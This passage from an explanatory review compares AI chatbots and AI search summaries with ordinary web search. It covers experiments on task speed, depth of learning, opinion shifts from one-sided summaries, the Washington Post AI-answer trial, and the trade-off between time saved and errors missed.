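Results are more favourable to chatbots in experiments that don't plant errors. Yazan and colleagues describe one by Liang and colleagues in which people used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. They performed about equally well with each, but with Bing Chat they were more satisfied and needed less time and fewer clicks.

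NIM's *How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making* describes a German research institute's experiment in which 1,503 people in the United States used ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks. ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and performed no worse. Yazan and colleagues' review also includes what appears to be the same experiment, by Kaiser and colleagues.

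Another experiment in that review compared people who checked claims using a chatbot with people who read passages from Wikipedia. The chatbot users were faster and about equally accurate overall, but they were less accurate when the chatbot's explanation was wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found, in a study with 812 participants, that access to AI advice raised the share of correct answers by about 6 to 7 percentage points. The advice also made people less willing to say that they didn't know, even when it was wrong. The comparison group had no help, so the gain might have been smaller, or absent, compared with people using a list of links.

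### Do people learn less?

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides the main evidence, from seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. Participants typically researched a topic with a chatbot or a search engine, then wrote advice about it for a friend. The researchers measured depth of knowledge using participants' own reports, human judges' ratings and software that analysed the text (Science News Explores, *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*).

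People who used AI summaries gained shallower knowledge in all the experiments. They were also less invested in the advice they wrote, and the advice was less informative. In some experiments, both groups had the same facts, so errors by the AI can't explain the difference. Melumad and Yun think the cause is the summary itself. Someone reading several pages about melatonin has to find the important points, notice where the pages differ and work out how they fit together, while a summary does this for them.

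*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) also describes a comparison in which everyone used Google and some learned from its AI Overview, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on using a separate chatbot.

These results are fairly convincing about the advice people wrote but less so about how much they understood, because someone may understand a topic well and still write a short, dull paragraph about it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, and that the topics may have mattered little to them. A person deciding whether to take melatonin every night might ask more questions or open more links.

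An earlier and much smaller experiment had a similar result. In Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), *Cognitive ease at a cost*, 91 university students used ChatGPT-3.5 or Google to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and make a recommendation. The task took less mental effort with ChatGPT, but the students who used it researched the question in less depth.

Other research suggests that summaries can help. Bink and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had both a chatbot and a search engine learned more, at least immediately after the task, even though they used the search results less. Older research has found that people remember more from a summary than from the full text, and are better at applying what they learned to related subjects.

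These findings may be compatible. A summary can make a fixed set of facts easier to remember, while people who do their own research may find more to say and take more interest in it. A test weeks later would help show which of these effects last.

### Do AI summaries change opinions?

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. Others had no summary. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary:

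| Compared with no summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

The researchers conclude that summaries moved attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support towards the side they presented, although only summaries of harms had a clear effect on policy support. The difference between summaries of harms and summaries of benefits was not statistically significant for any outcome, so the results do not show that either kind is more persuasive. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to intended behaviour or policy support.

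These summaries were one-sided by design, so the main concern is what they left out. The experiment probably shows what happens when an AI answer presents only one side of a debate, which not all AI answers do. We also can't tell from it whether AI has any special influence, because the control page had no summary. A paragraph written by a person and put in the same place might have had the same effect.

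Even so, people who read only a one-sided summary miss the disagreement that Kirsten and colleagues usually found in Google's top results for uncertain questions. Earlier work cited by Xu, Dash and colleagues also found that an opinionated language model can reinforce people's existing views.

### Did AI answers narrow what newspaper readers saw?

The largest experiment on breadth of reading ran on the *Washington Post*'s website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the records of 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's archive. The *Post* randomly assigned 26,639 of them to see its ordinary search results and the other 10,922 to see an AI answer citing up to five articles, with the same kind of results below it.

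The researchers wanted to know whether AI answers would narrow people's reading or leave them with less in common. They used software to estimate how much of each article was about each of 58 topics, then calculated an effective number of topics:

effective number of topics = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of a person's reading on a given topic. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4. Someone whose reading is half politics, a quarter sport and a quarter health scores about 2.8, because it covers fewer topics and is less evenly spread.

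| | Ordinary results | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective topics across all readers | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics, per reader | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Readers reached by widely read topics | 36.9% | 55.4% |

By these measures, AI answers widened the range of what individual readers read and spread the whole audience's attention more evenly. They also gave readers more in common, because more people encountered the topics that were already widely read. This is good evidence that AI answers don't necessarily trap people in narrow interests.

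But the table counts every AI answer shown on screen as read, whether or not anyone read it. It assigns each answer the average mix of topics in the articles it cites, so an answer citing five articles can add several topics without a click. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' range of topics was not significantly different, and slightly fewer readers reached the widely read topics (35.1% compared with 36.9%). The articles people opened still shifted towards less popular topics, and attention across the whole audience was less concentrated.

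The benefit to individual readers therefore depends on how much of the answers they read, which the experiment didn't measure. It also didn't measure what readers remembered or whether the answers were accurate. Readers did search 29% more often and open 6% more articles overall, although they opened fewer per search. Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, reduced clicks to outside websites. The *Post*'s cited articles and any follow-up searches were all on its own site.

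Limiting the search to one newspaper's archive also removes most of the problem of source credibility. Every article has been through the paper's editorial process, so readers don't have to work out whether the source of a claim about melatonin is a newsroom, a supplement seller or someone who has planted false information. Readers who trust the *Post* already have a reasonable basis for judging the source.

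Readers still have to trust the AI's choice and summary of the articles. It could cite an old story that later reporting has corrected, or leave out an important qualification. Every article comes from one newspaper, so a wider range of topics doesn't mean a wider range of publishers or viewpoints. The result may not apply to an answer engine that searches the open web, where a broader selection can include worse sources.

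### Is the time saved worth the errors missed?

The car experiment allows a rough estimate. The AI tool saved 1.8 minutes per choice. Everyone who received a wrong answer followed it, while 93% of the search engine's users got the difficult choice right. If those figures held elsewhere, and the two groups did equally well when the AI was right, then:

minutes saved per extra mistake = 1.8 ÷ (0.93 × share of AI answers that are wrong)

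People save about 19 minutes for each extra mistake if one answer in ten is wrong, which is close to the 9% that Oumi found for AI Overviews on hard trivia, and more than three hours if one in a hundred is wrong. The real figures could be quite different, because people with a list of links may also get wrong the questions an AI gets wrong, and some users check the AI's answers. But the calculation shows why a more accurate AI can be worth relying on even if people are no better at spotting its mistakes.

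The same error rate can be acceptable for one task and not for another. Saving nineteen minutes may be worth a slightly worse choice of theme park, but not a mistake about whether melatonin is safe to take with another medicine. The experiments mostly favour AI answers for routine comparisons and for facts that are easy to correct later. People have more reason to open several pages when they are making a medical decision, when sources conflict, or when they want to understand a subject well enough to explain it.

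Some people are better able than others to use the faster option well. When Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to find the right answer. People who felt familiar with the topic were less likely to, perhaps because a plausible mistake fitted what they thought they knew. In Xu, Dash and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, summaries of benefits influenced people more when they were less familiar with the issue. Familiarity may therefore do more to keep people's opinions from being swayed than to help them catch factual errors.
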